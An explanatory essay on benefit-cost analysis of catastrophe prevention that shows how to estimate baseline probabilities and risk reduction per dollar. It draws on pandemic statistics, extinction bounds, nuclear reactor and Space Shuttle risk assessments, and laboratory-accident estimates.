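# Estimating Catastrophe Probabilities and Risk Reduction per Dollar in Benefit-Cost Analysis

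## What a benefit-cost analysis of catastrophe prevention needs to know

To judge a public policy with benefit-cost analysis, analysts put a money value on its effects on people and compare the total with the policy's cost. Governments routinely use this method for measures that save a modest number of lives each year, such as pollution limits and safer roads. A policy passes if its total benefits exceed its total costs, so that the people who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off. Because nobody has to pay that compensation and the test doesn't account for how gains and losses are distributed among groups, officials treat the result as one input among several.

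The same method can apply to catastrophes, such as a pandemic from an engineered virus or a disaster caused by advanced AI. Two of the inputs are hard to estimate. The first is the baseline probability, which is the chance of the catastrophe over a stated period if nobody does anything new. The second is how much a given sum of money lowers that chance. Economists have much more practice with the remaining inputs.

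### The value of a statistical life

To compare lives saved with dollars spent, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. The reduction would save one life on average and the group would pay $10 million in total, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The agency found the term misleading and proposed replacing it.

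Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, from what buyers spend on smoke detectors or car safety options, and from surveys asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. US agencies rely on the wage studies. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates yearly, puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and real incomes have risen. For the US health department, Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

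Agencies do not always use such a value. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting money values on avoided deaths in new clean air rules for fine particles and ozone, saying its past valuations were too uncertain, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026).

A value drawn from small everyday risks can carry over to an event that kills millions, as long as the policy changes each person's own risk only slightly, as most prevention programmes do. It is less settled whether the value should depend on how people die. People seem willing to pay more to avoid cancer than to avoid a fatal accident. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* suggests a higher value for preventing deaths in an engineered pandemic or in the famine after a nuclear war.

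### Discounting

Prevention costs money now, and any benefits come later. People generally prefer to have benefits sooner and bear costs later, so analysts reduce future amounts before adding them up. They express each amount in real terms, with general inflation removed, and multiply it by the discount factor 1/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the amount arrives. A worked table in the UK government's appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2026), uses a rate of 3.5%, at which a £1,000 benefit five years away is worth £842 today.

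The choice of discount rate matters even over one decade. A benefit ten years away keeps 74% of its value at a 3% rate and 51% at 7%. Official rates differ between countries and sometimes between money and health.

### The formula and a worked example

For a single, well-defined catastrophe the calculation is short. Multiply the absolute risk reduction (the fall in probability, in percentage points) by the deaths if the event happens, by the value of a statistical life and by the discount factor. Then add the economic loss that the programme avoids, which needs the same weighting by probability and the same discounting. In symbols:

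Benefit = Δp × (D × V + L) × d

Here Δp is the absolute risk reduction, D is the number of deaths if the event happens, V is the value of a statistical life, L is the economic loss if the event happens, and d is the discount factor. D includes only people whose benefits count in the analysis. For a national government, these are usually its own residents, and here only those alive now. L should exclude the victims' lost income, because their willingness to pay to stay alive already reflects it.

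In an invented country of 50 million people, the government fears a pandemic that would kill 1 million people and cost the economy $2 trillion. It puts the chance of such a pandemic in the next ten years at 2%. A $5 billion programme, paid for up front, would lower that chance to 1.9%. The value of a statistical life is a round $10 million, and the discount rate is 3%. The whole benefit is discounted as if it arrived at the end of the decade, which is cautious because a pandemic could come in any year.

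| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | 2.0% − 1.9% | 0.1 points |
| Deaths avoided, on average | 0.001 × 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Value of those deaths avoided | 1,000 × $10 million | $10 billion |
| Economic loss avoided, on average | 0.001 × $2 trillion | $2 billion |
| Present value of both | $12 billion × 0.744 | $8.9 billion |
| Net benefit | $8.9 billion − $5 billion | $3.9 billion |

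The programme passes, with about $1.80 of benefit for each dollar of cost. The benefit in the table is an average. In 999 decades out of 1,000 the programme makes no difference to whether the pandemic happens, and in the remaining one it saves a million people. For each resident, the programme cuts the risk of death by 1 in 50,000. At $10 million per statistical life, that cut is worth $200 before discounting, and it costs $100.

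Now suppose that nobody can say whether the programme really buys 0.1 points. The analyst can turn the formula around and ask how large the reduction would have to be for benefits just to equal the cost C:

Break-even Δp = C / [(D × V + L) × d]

With the numbers above, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by 0.056 percentage points, from 2% to about 1.94%. British guidance calls this break-even figure a switching value. An official who is confident that the programme reduces the risk by more than this can approve it without settling how much more.

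The calculation also gives the minimum baseline risk at which the programme could be worthwhile. No programme can remove more risk than exists, so if the true chance of this pandemic over the decade were below 0.056%, even eliminating the risk would not justify spending $5 billion.

Solving for the break-even risk reduction also helps show which inputs create the most uncertainty. Across the health department's range for the value of a statistical life, the break-even reduction varies only from about 0.03 to 0.08 points. Estimates of catastrophe probabilities can differ by far more than that. To complete the argument, an analyst still has to give reasons for thinking that the real reduction is larger than the break-even value.

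### Absolute and relative reductions

A programme that lowers a risk from 2% to 1.9% cuts it by 0.1 percentage points (the absolute reduction), or 5% of the baseline (the relative reduction). Only the absolute reduction goes into the formula, but specialists often find the relative reduction easier to judge. An engineer may be able to estimate what share of leaks a better laboratory seal would stop, but have no idea how often leaks start pandemics.

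Confusing relative and absolute risk reductions can reverse a result. If the baseline in the example is 0.2% instead of 2%, the same 5% relative reduction lowers the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. The benefit falls to about $0.9 billion, and the programme fails the benefit-cost test by a wide margin. Two experts who agree on a measure's relative reduction will reach estimates of its benefit that differ tenfold if their baselines do.

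Analysts sometimes assume an absolute reduction in risk directly, so the baseline drops out of the formula. The baseline still determines whether the assumption is believable. For example, Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade, which is roughly 5% of their baseline of about 1.85%. A reader who thinks that baseline is ten times too high would have to believe that the programme removes more than half of the risk.

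### What the probability is a probability of

"The risk of a pandemic" has no definite probability until its severity and time period are specified. Estimates collected by Shulman and Thornley show how much the severity threshold matters, even when the same person or group makes both estimates. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 1 billion people before 2100 and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. The gap is wider for nuclear war. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 1,000.

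The number of deaths in the formula has to match the threshold. Multiplying a 10% chance of "at least 1 billion deaths" by the number of deaths in an extinction greatly overstates the benefit. Multiplying by 1 billion understates it, because "at least" includes worse events. Shulman and Thornley take this more cautious approach. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and count 5 billion deaths. A single threshold also leaves out the programme's effect on smaller disasters. A fuller analysis would divide outcomes into bands of severity and add up the benefits across them.

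Converting a probability from one period to another also takes care. If an event has probability p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Solving the same equation for p converts the risk over a long period to the risk over a shorter one. Shulman and Thornley start from a 17% risk over a century from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war combined. They solve 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17% to get a risk of about 1.85% per decade, which is equivalent to about 0.19% per year. Dividing 17% by ten gives a similar decade risk of 1.7%, but division is less accurate for larger risks. It turns a 50% risk over a century into 5% per decade, when the correct figure is 6.7%.

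A small yearly probability can look like a small risk until it is converted to a probability over a century. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war within a century alongside an aggregate of forecasts that puts the chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, and they describe the published estimates as roughly in line with Ord's. Held constant for a hundred years, 0.38% a year comes to about 32%. Part of the difference may arise because a nuclear war between two countries need not be full-scale, but the estimates agree less closely than they appear to before the conversion.

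All of these conversions assume that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for new technologies. Shulman and Thornley concede that AI and pandemic risk may peak more than a decade from now. The next ten years would then be safer than an even spread implies, although they expect better preparation later to offset some of this difference. If most of a century's risk falls in its fourth decade, a programme that runs only for the first ten years and has no lasting effect will not reduce that risk.

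### The whole budget and the next dollar

Dividing the absolute reduction by the cost gives the risk reduction per dollar. In the invented country, it averages 0.02 points per billion dollars over the whole $5 billion. Suppose the government funds the best measures first, so that successive billions reduce the risk by 0.05, 0.025, 0.015, 0.007 and 0.003 points, for the same total of 0.1. Each billion must reduce the risk by about 0.011 points to break even. The average is well above that, but the last two billions fall short. Stopping at $3 billion would leave the country about $1.1 billion better off than spending the full $5 billion.

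A government that already spends something on prevention and is deciding whether to spend more needs to know the effect of the next dollar, which economists call the marginal effect. The marginal effect usually falls below the average as the good opportunities run out, but it can also be above the average. For example, a network of sensors for new pathogens may detect little until it covers most large cities. You cannot tell which case applies from a single figure for a whole package. Shulman and Thornley, who estimate the effect of one large bundle of measures, note that the best measures in it must reduce risk more per dollar than the bundle as a whole, which implies that others reduce it less.

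### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Since the economist Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921, many writers have used "risk" for chances we can calculate and "uncertainty" for those we can't. Official usage is looser. The UK government defines uncertainty as the assumptions in an appraisal that "are not fully known", and risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. In discussions of catastrophes, "risk" often just means the probability of the event.

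The formula can handle ordinary uncertainty about the risk reduction, Δp. The benefit is proportional to Δp, so only the average Δp matters, provided that the other inputs do not vary with it. Suppose the analyst thinks the programme in the example is equally likely to reduce the risk by 0.01 or 0.19 points. The average is 0.1 points, so the expected benefit is still $8.9 billion.

Under deep uncertainty, analysts cannot calculate that average because they cannot agree on, or defend, a probability distribution or a model. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US research institute RAND, also counts disagreement about how to value the outcomes as deep uncertainty. Suppose one group of experts estimates 0.01 points and another 0.19, and nobody can justify any particular weighting of the two. The programme passes only if the higher estimate gets a weight above roughly 26%, so the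 verdict depends on a number for which there is no evidence. Disputes about AI catastrophe often reach this point before anyone assigns a probability, because researchers disagree about the model itself, including how training shapes a system's goals and whether developers would notice a dangerous system in time.

### Why road safety is easier

Road safety analysts rarely face this problem. About 41,000 people a year died on US roads over the past decade, according to the count Shulman and Thornley cite, so analysts can take the baseline almost directly from the records. They can also observe the effect of a safety measure. For example, engineers can put barriers on some roads, leave similar roads alone and compare the crashes. The roads without barriers show roughly what would have happened on the others if no barriers had been installed. Every estimate of risk reduction needs this counterfactual.

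Both kinds of evidence are missing for the largest catastrophes. No event has killed 5 billion people, so there is no frequency to measure. Shulman and Thornley instead use near misses, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology. There is also no untreated copy of the world to compare ours with.

Waiting for results would not help much either. If a measure cut US road deaths by 5%, about 2,000 fewer people would die each year, which is about ten times the variation that chance alone produces in the yearly total. But the same 5% cut in the invented country lowers the pandemic risk from 2% to 1.9% per decade, and the most likely outcome is a decade without a pandemic, whether or not the programme worked. An observer would need about 300,000 decades with the programme and as many without it to tell the two probabilities apart by the usual statistical standards.

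## Probabilities from historical records

For a catastrophe that has happened before, the simplest estimate of the baseline probability is the number of events divided by the number of years. Influenza caused four pandemics between 1900 and 2025, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in 126 years is about 3.2% a year.

The count of four pandemics in 126 years could easily have been two or seven by chance. If pandemics start independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.9% to 8% a year. Only one of them, the 1918 influenza, killed tens of millions of people. For pandemics that severe, the interval is 0.02% to 4.4% a year, and its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end.

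### When nothing has happened yet

Many kinds of catastrophe do not appear in the historical record at all. If the yearly probability of an event is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 years without an event, a yearly probability above 3% is hard to believe, because it would have given a more than 95% chance of at least one event. After 1,000 years without an event, the upper limit is 0.3%.

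The United States and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. By the rule of three, those 77 years make a yearly probability above 3.9% implausible, but they hardly help to distinguish between smaller probabilities. The aggregate forecast that Shulman and Thornley cite is 0.38% a year, which implies a 75% chance of no nuclear war in 77 years. Ord's 5% a century for a full-scale war is roughly 0.05% a year, less than a seventh of that rate, and implies a 96% chance.

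The rule therefore gives only an upper limit, so an analyst who needs a best estimate must find it another way. Establishing a low limit also takes a very long record. The $5 billion programme in the invented country could not pay for itself if the pandemic risk was below 0.056% a decade. To show from the historical record alone that the risk was that low, the government would need about 54,000 years without such a pandemic.

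### Extending the curve beyond the largest event

Smaller events provide some information about larger ones. Analysts can fit a curve to the sizes of all recorded events and use it to estimate the chance of an event larger than any on record. The estimate depends on how fast the curve falls as size increases. Human heights have a thin tail, so nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Epidemic deaths have a heavy tail, in which events many times larger than the typical one are rare but still matter.

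The standard heavy tail is a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to x^(−α). The tail exponent α is smaller for heavier tails. At any point on the tail, the chance of exceeding a size ten times larger is lower by a factor of 10^α.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, fitted such a curve to 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They had death counts for 182 of them. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and for the remaining 105 they knew only the dates. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics, and they wanted to describe how epidemics develop without medical intervention.

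Their measure of size is intensity, meaning deaths per year of the epidemic for every thousand people alive in the world. The 1918 influenza scores 5.7. Above a low threshold of 0.001, they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, a flexible curve that turns into a power law for large events. The chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity i is

H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−0.71)

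In this formula, 0.38 is the share of epidemics above the threshold, and the tail exponent is 0.71. The formula implies that about 1 epidemic in 280 reaches the intensity of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

The yearly probability also depends on how many epidemics start each year, which varied ninefold over the record. Marani and colleagues kept the size curve fixed and let this number vary. In a year with n epidemics, the chance that none exceeds intensity i is (1 − H(i))^n, which they averaged over 20-year windows. For the years around 1918, they estimated a 1.1% yearly chance of an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza, which implies about three new epidemics a year. For 2000 to 2019, when fewer than one epidemic started per year, the estimate is 0.25%, or once in 400 years (95% interval 332 to 489).

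The paper estimates that a pandemic as deadly as Covid, with 2.5 million deaths a year (an intensity of 0.33), has a return time of 59 years (55 to 64), or a 1.7% chance each year. Lockdowns and other measures held that death toll down. If there would have been eight times as many deaths without them, the return time becomes 209 years. The paper's headline figure, a 38% chance of a Covid-like pandemic in a 100-year lifetime, is based on the 209-year return time. With a return time of 59 years, the lifetime chance would be about 82%.

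The intervals look narrow because they account only for errors in historical death counts. The researchers changed every recorded intensity at random by up to 50% in either direction, refitted the curve 10,000 times and measured the spread of the results. This method leaves out the role of chance in which epidemics occurred. Only 151 epidemics lie above the threshold, and with so few, the standard large-sample formula for this kind of fit gives a range of about 0.56 to 0.98 for the tail exponent.

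The table fixes the chance of a Covid-sized epidemic at 1.7% a year and uses the power law to estimate the chances of larger ones. Death tolls are for today's population.

| Intensity compared with Covid | Deaths per year | Yearly chance, α = 0.56 | Yearly chance, α = 0.71 | Yearly chance, α = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2.5 million | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 10 times | 25 million | 0.47% | 0.33% | 0.18% |
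| 100 times | 250 million | 0.13% | 0.065% | 0.019% |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 billion | 0.036% | 0.013% | 0.002% |

Changing the exponent by 0.1 changes the probability of a tenfold larger event by about a quarter, and the effect compounds with each further factor of ten. At 1,000 times the intensity of Covid, the highest and lowest estimates in the table differ 18-fold. The last two rows also cover epidemics larger than any in the data, so their estimates rely on the assumption that larger epidemics arise in the same way as smaller ones.

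An exponent below 1 causes a further problem for benefit-cost analysis because the curve, taken literally, has an infinite average. With α at 0.71, each tenfold band of intensity contributes about twice as much to average deaths as the band below it. The economist Martin Weitzman used this feature of fat tails in a theorem on the limits of benefit-cost analysis. The real average is finite because the world's population is finite, but the estimate depends heavily on where the analyst cuts off the curve.

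### Simulated pandemics

Insurers face the same shortage of data with hurricanes and earthquakes, so they simulate disasters. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, did this for influenza, coronaviruses and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. Each simulated outbreak starts with one infected person. The model draws the pathogen's transmissibility, incubation period and fatality rate from probability distributions, then spreads the infection through thousands of local populations linked by commuting and air travel. Public health measures, and sometimes a vaccine, slow the spread. The researchers simulated the coming year 100,000 times. The share of simulated years in which deaths exceed a given level is the estimated yearly probability of exceeding that level.

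The model still uses historical records for its inputs. According to the annexes to the 2025 book version, in Disease Control Priorities' *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the model assumes that the gaps between influenza pandemics follow a Weibull distribution fitted to past gaps, with a mean of about 30 years. It also assumes that SARS-like coronaviruses emerge at random about once every nine years. The modellers relied more on expert judgement for inputs with few precedents, such as how countries would respond.

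In the model, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Most years add almost nothing to this average. Events that kill more than 50 million people make up only 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks but cause 68% of the deaths.

The estimated probability of a Covid-sized pandemic depends on whether one counts only reported deaths. Countries had reported about 6.5 million Covid deaths by the end of 2022, and Madhav and colleagues give a 2–3% yearly chance of a pandemic with at least that reported toll. Official counts miss many deaths, though. The same researchers consider 11 to 12 million direct deaths in 2020 and 2021 consistent with the World Health Organization's estimates, and their model gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a pandemic that directly kills 10 million or more, reported or not. The two estimates would roughly agree if deaths in the model's simulated pandemics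 were under-reported to the same degree as Covid deaths were.

The spread is wider for the 1918 pandemic. Its 20 to 100 million deaths are equivalent to 87 to 433 million in the 2020 population. The simulations give a 0.8% yearly chance of more than 80 million deaths and a 0.1% yearly chance of 220 million or more. A separate table of historical comparisons in the 2023 paper, based on reported deaths, puts the chance of another pandemic like 1918 below 0.001% a year and below 1% a decade. These two figures are consistent if the yearly one is a probability of 0.001, or 0.1%, so the percent sign is probably an error. Using the printed figure in a benefit-cost analysis would then understate the risk a hundredfold.

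These intervals are narrow too. The once-in-a-century pandemic kills 68 million people, with a 95% interval of 58 to 80 million, but the researchers got that interval by repeatedly sampling from their simulated years, so it shows whether they ran enough simulations. They acknowledge that it leaves out uncertainty about the model's inputs and structure. They gave no interval for the 2.5 million average because it would suggest false precision. Madhav and colleagues did not change the headline estimates in the 2025 version.

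For pandemics about the size of Covid, the curve and the simulations agree fairly well. The curve gives an annual probability of 1.7%, and the simulations give 2% to 4%. They disagree much more about larger pandemics. In the simulations, the once-in-1,000-years pandemic is only about three times as deadly as the once-in-100-years one, which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 2. With the curve's exponent of 0.71, it would be about 26 times as intense. The difference between measuring intensity and measuring total deaths cannot explain a gap this large. A more likely reason is that the modellers gave the fatality rate of pandemic influenza a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2.17, which gives the simulated death tolls a much thinner tail. An analyst can therefore defend a baseline for a Covid-sized natural pandemic to within a factor of two or three, but the baseline for a pandemic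 that kills a billion people depends mostly on the choice of curve.

### Natural extinction and the survivors' record

Humans have never gone extinct, so the historical count is zero, but the record is very long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to estimate an upper bound on the combined risk from all natural causes, including unknown ones. If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 67,000 per year.

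The researchers chose slightly different cut-offs. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving this long is one tenth of what it would be with almost no risk. At 1 in 14,000 it is one millionth, so they treat higher rates as practically excluded. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the one-tenth ceiling to 1 in 870,000. Over a century, the two one-tenth ceilings come to about 0.1% and 0.01%.

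A critic can object that we would see this record of survival however dangerous our world had been, because only a species that has survived can study its past. If scientists take 200,000 years to evolve, any scientist will look back on 200,000 years of survival.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the objection works only if observers cannot arrive early. If extinction typically struck after 1,000 years, while a species capable of science typically took a million years to develop, a few lineages would still produce scientists. Nearly all of those lineages would have developed unusually fast, after about 1,000 years on average. Their scientists would find a short history behind them, so a long history is still evidence of a low extinction rate. When they modelled the arrival of observers as a single chance event, the correction raised their upper bounds by less than a factor of two,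 even if observers were extremely slow to appear.

The reply fails if observers need a fixed time to develop. If science requires exactly 200,000 years, for example, surviving that long is no evidence about the risk. A process with many required steps can have nearly fixed timing. The researchers find this implausible for humans. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is suggestive at best, because toolmaking is very different from fossil dating. Species whose survival has no bearing on whether humans exist to study them provide better support. Estimated extinction rates for mammals run up to about 1.8 per million species-years, which is well below the ceilings based on 200,000 years, although that highest estimate is above the 1 in 870,000 figure.

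The objection is much weaker for pandemics and wars. Survivorship seriously distorts a record only when the event would have removed most of the people who might later have recorded it, and the 1918 influenza left plenty of people to do so.

### Changing rates and new dangers

The extinction ceiling applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. It may not hold for natural disease, because air travel can spread a disease that would once have died out in one region. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for the extinction risk from natural disease to exceed 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk at least 14-fold under their most cautious ceiling and at least 870-fold under their tightest.

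Epidemic rates have changed within living memory. Marani and colleagues calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often as now, which they consider possible within decades, a 1918-sized epidemic would recur every 127 years instead of every 400. Fortune's *These 4 lethal viruses could fuel the next pandemic, new research says* reports a projection that deaths from a handful of animal-borne viruses will rise 12-fold by 2050. Vaccines and better surveillance lower the risk. A four-century average reflects neither trend, and an analyst who adjusts for them relies on a forecast as well as the historical record.

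None of the epidemics recorded from 1600 to 1945 came from an engineered pathogen, so their sizes may not indicate how deadly one could be. Madhav and colleagues leave out deliberate releases and laboratory accidents, which is partly why they describe their results as a lower bound. To include these events, they would have to model the abilities and strategies of terrorist groups and the safety practices of particular laboratories.

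The rule of three is little help with a new technology. If people have been able to build a certain kind of dangerous pathogen for ten years and no catastrophe has followed, the exact version of the rule excludes only yearly probabilities above 26%. For a kind of AI system that has existed for three years, the limit is 63%. Even these limits hold only if each year repeats the same trial, and AI developers replace their systems with more capable ones several times a year.

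## Probabilities built from chains of events

A catastrophe that has never happened may still depend on smaller failures that happen often. Engineers can count how often pumps, valves and operators fail even if no reactor has melted down. Probabilistic risk assessment makes use of those counts. The analyst splits an accident into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

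P(accident) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If several rare chains lead to the same accident, the analyst adds up their probabilities.

Nuclear regulators took up the method because the operating record was too short to show that major accidents were rare. In the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a contractor to estimate the likelihood of a major accident from the few years of data then available. The contractor could conclude only that such an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of reactor operation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In a fleet of 1,000 reactors, that limit would allow two major accidents a year.

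### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first large assessment of this kind. The water-cooled reactors it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record excludes only a yearly risk above 1.5% per reactor.

The team used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. The core melts this way once in 100,000 reactor-years. The 1 in 100 comes from a fault tree, which starts from the failure of the emergency cooling and works back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and operator mistakes that could cause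 it.

The team added up the probabilities of the paths and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. It judged its accident probabilities to be uncertain by a factor of five either way. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought a missing one was unlikely to change the overall risk much. Critics attacked the calculations, and in January 1979 the Commission announced that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's numerical estimates of overall risk. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the Commission's history, acknowledges that the summary sounded more certain than the data allowed.

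The operating record of the world's reactors can now be compared with the study's prediction, though the result depends on what counts as an accident. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three core melts in 15,080 reactor-years to the end of 2012: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the prediction. Rose and Sweeting (2016) get one per 3,704. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts each of the three damaged Fukushima reactors and adds three smaller meltdowns, which gives one per 1,906, or about ten times the prediction. The lowest of these rates is within the study's margin of error, but the highest is well outside it. None of them is a perfect test of the prediction, because they cover reactors worldwide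 and the study covered only American designs.

Of the three accidents, Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a kind of risk that analysts had already modelled. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, a possibility the study had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that no risk analysis then covered. Counting only Fukushima gives one melt in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the predicted 1 in 20,000. If this attribution is right, Rasmussen's team estimated the chains of events it modelled fairly well, and most of the error came from chains it left out.

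### Backups that fail together

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of events quickly produces a very small number, which is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier failures have happened. Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each of which fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. But if both pumps also draw power from a single cable that fails one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900, and about 90% of that risk comes from the cable.

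Raju cites a 1966 estimate in which General Electric gave each of three reactor subsystems a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year and multiplied these chances to get 1 in a million. He also considers the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima, 12 of which the tsunami disabled at once. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

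Manufacturers still publish very low figures. Westinghouse estimated one core-damage accident per 2 million reactor-years for its AP1000 reactor, and Areva estimated one per 1.4 million for its EPR. Raju calculates that accident rates this low are almost impossible to reconcile with the historical record, even if safety has improved steadily. His argument is strong against the industry's methods but weaker against any one new design, which could be much safer than the older reactors in that record.

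### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew 135 times and lost its crew twice, a rate of about 1 in 68. Benjamin and colleagues list the estimates analysts had made of this risk. In 1982, a contractor relying on engineering judgement put the chance of losing the crew at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later, another contractor made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. NASA's own partial assessments gave 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. The full models it built after the second accident gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90.

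The record rules out the 1982 estimate fairly firmly. If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more crews in 135 flights would have been below 1%. The record doesn't narrow the risk much further, because two accidents in 135 flights are compatible with an average risk anywhere from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight.

NASA analysts later applied their final model to the earlier flights, using what the accidents had taught them, and estimated a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. This is another model result. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row is only about 12%, so the estimate implies some luck. Hamlin also found that the risk fell markedly only after the accidents had revealed its main sources.

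Engineers already knew about both of those sources. The rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. The engineers underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had come home safely. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that just before the first accident, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. For other rockets, the ratio depended on how the developers had worked. It was about ten for the Soviet Soyuz family, developed from scratch in a great hurry, and about one for the American Delta, built from proven parts.

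An analyst who multiplies a calculated baseline by such a ratio should be careful about applying the model's relative risk reduction to the result. Suppose an assessment finds a 1% risk, but the true risk is 5% because the model omits some causes. If a programme halves only the risk from the modelled causes, the absolute reduction is 0.5 percentage points, as the model predicts. Applying the 50% reduction to the corrected 5% baseline would give 2.5 points, which overstates the benefit fivefold.

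### Laboratory accidents

In gain-of-function research, biologists make a virus more transmissible or more deadly in order to study it. A pandemic could start if a worker became infected and passed the virus on outside the laboratory. The shortest useful chain therefore combines the chance that a worker is infected with the chance that the infection spreads worldwide.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the probability of the first event in the chain, a laboratory infection, from US records of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used the same records to estimate an 18% chance of at least one escape if ten laboratories worked with these pathogens for ten years. Their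 worst case uses a higher escape rate from an early government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas.

The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and commissioned a fuller assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The assessment compared the risk from modified viruses with the risk from natural strains, as Casagrande (2016) describes in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. The government had also wanted an estimate of absolute risk, but Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that too much data was missing to provide one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, nevertheless draw an absolute range from the assessment.

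The lowest estimate comes from the virologist Ron Fouchier, who did some of the disputed experiments. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the field, he started from the same data as Lipsitch and Inglesby but accounted for the special precautions in his own work.

| Estimate | Chance of an infection or escape | Chance that it starts a pandemic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
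| Lipsitch and Inglesby, national records | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 5–60% | 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, one institute's records | 1% per full-time worker-year | 5–60% | 0.05–0.6% per worker-year |
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | 2.4% per laboratory-year | 30% | 27% for ten laboratories over ten years |
| Gryphon, as read by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Many accident paths | Simulated outbreaks | 0.002–0.1% a year for all such US research |
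| Fouchier | National records, reduced for precautions | Reduced for precautions | Once in 33 billion years |

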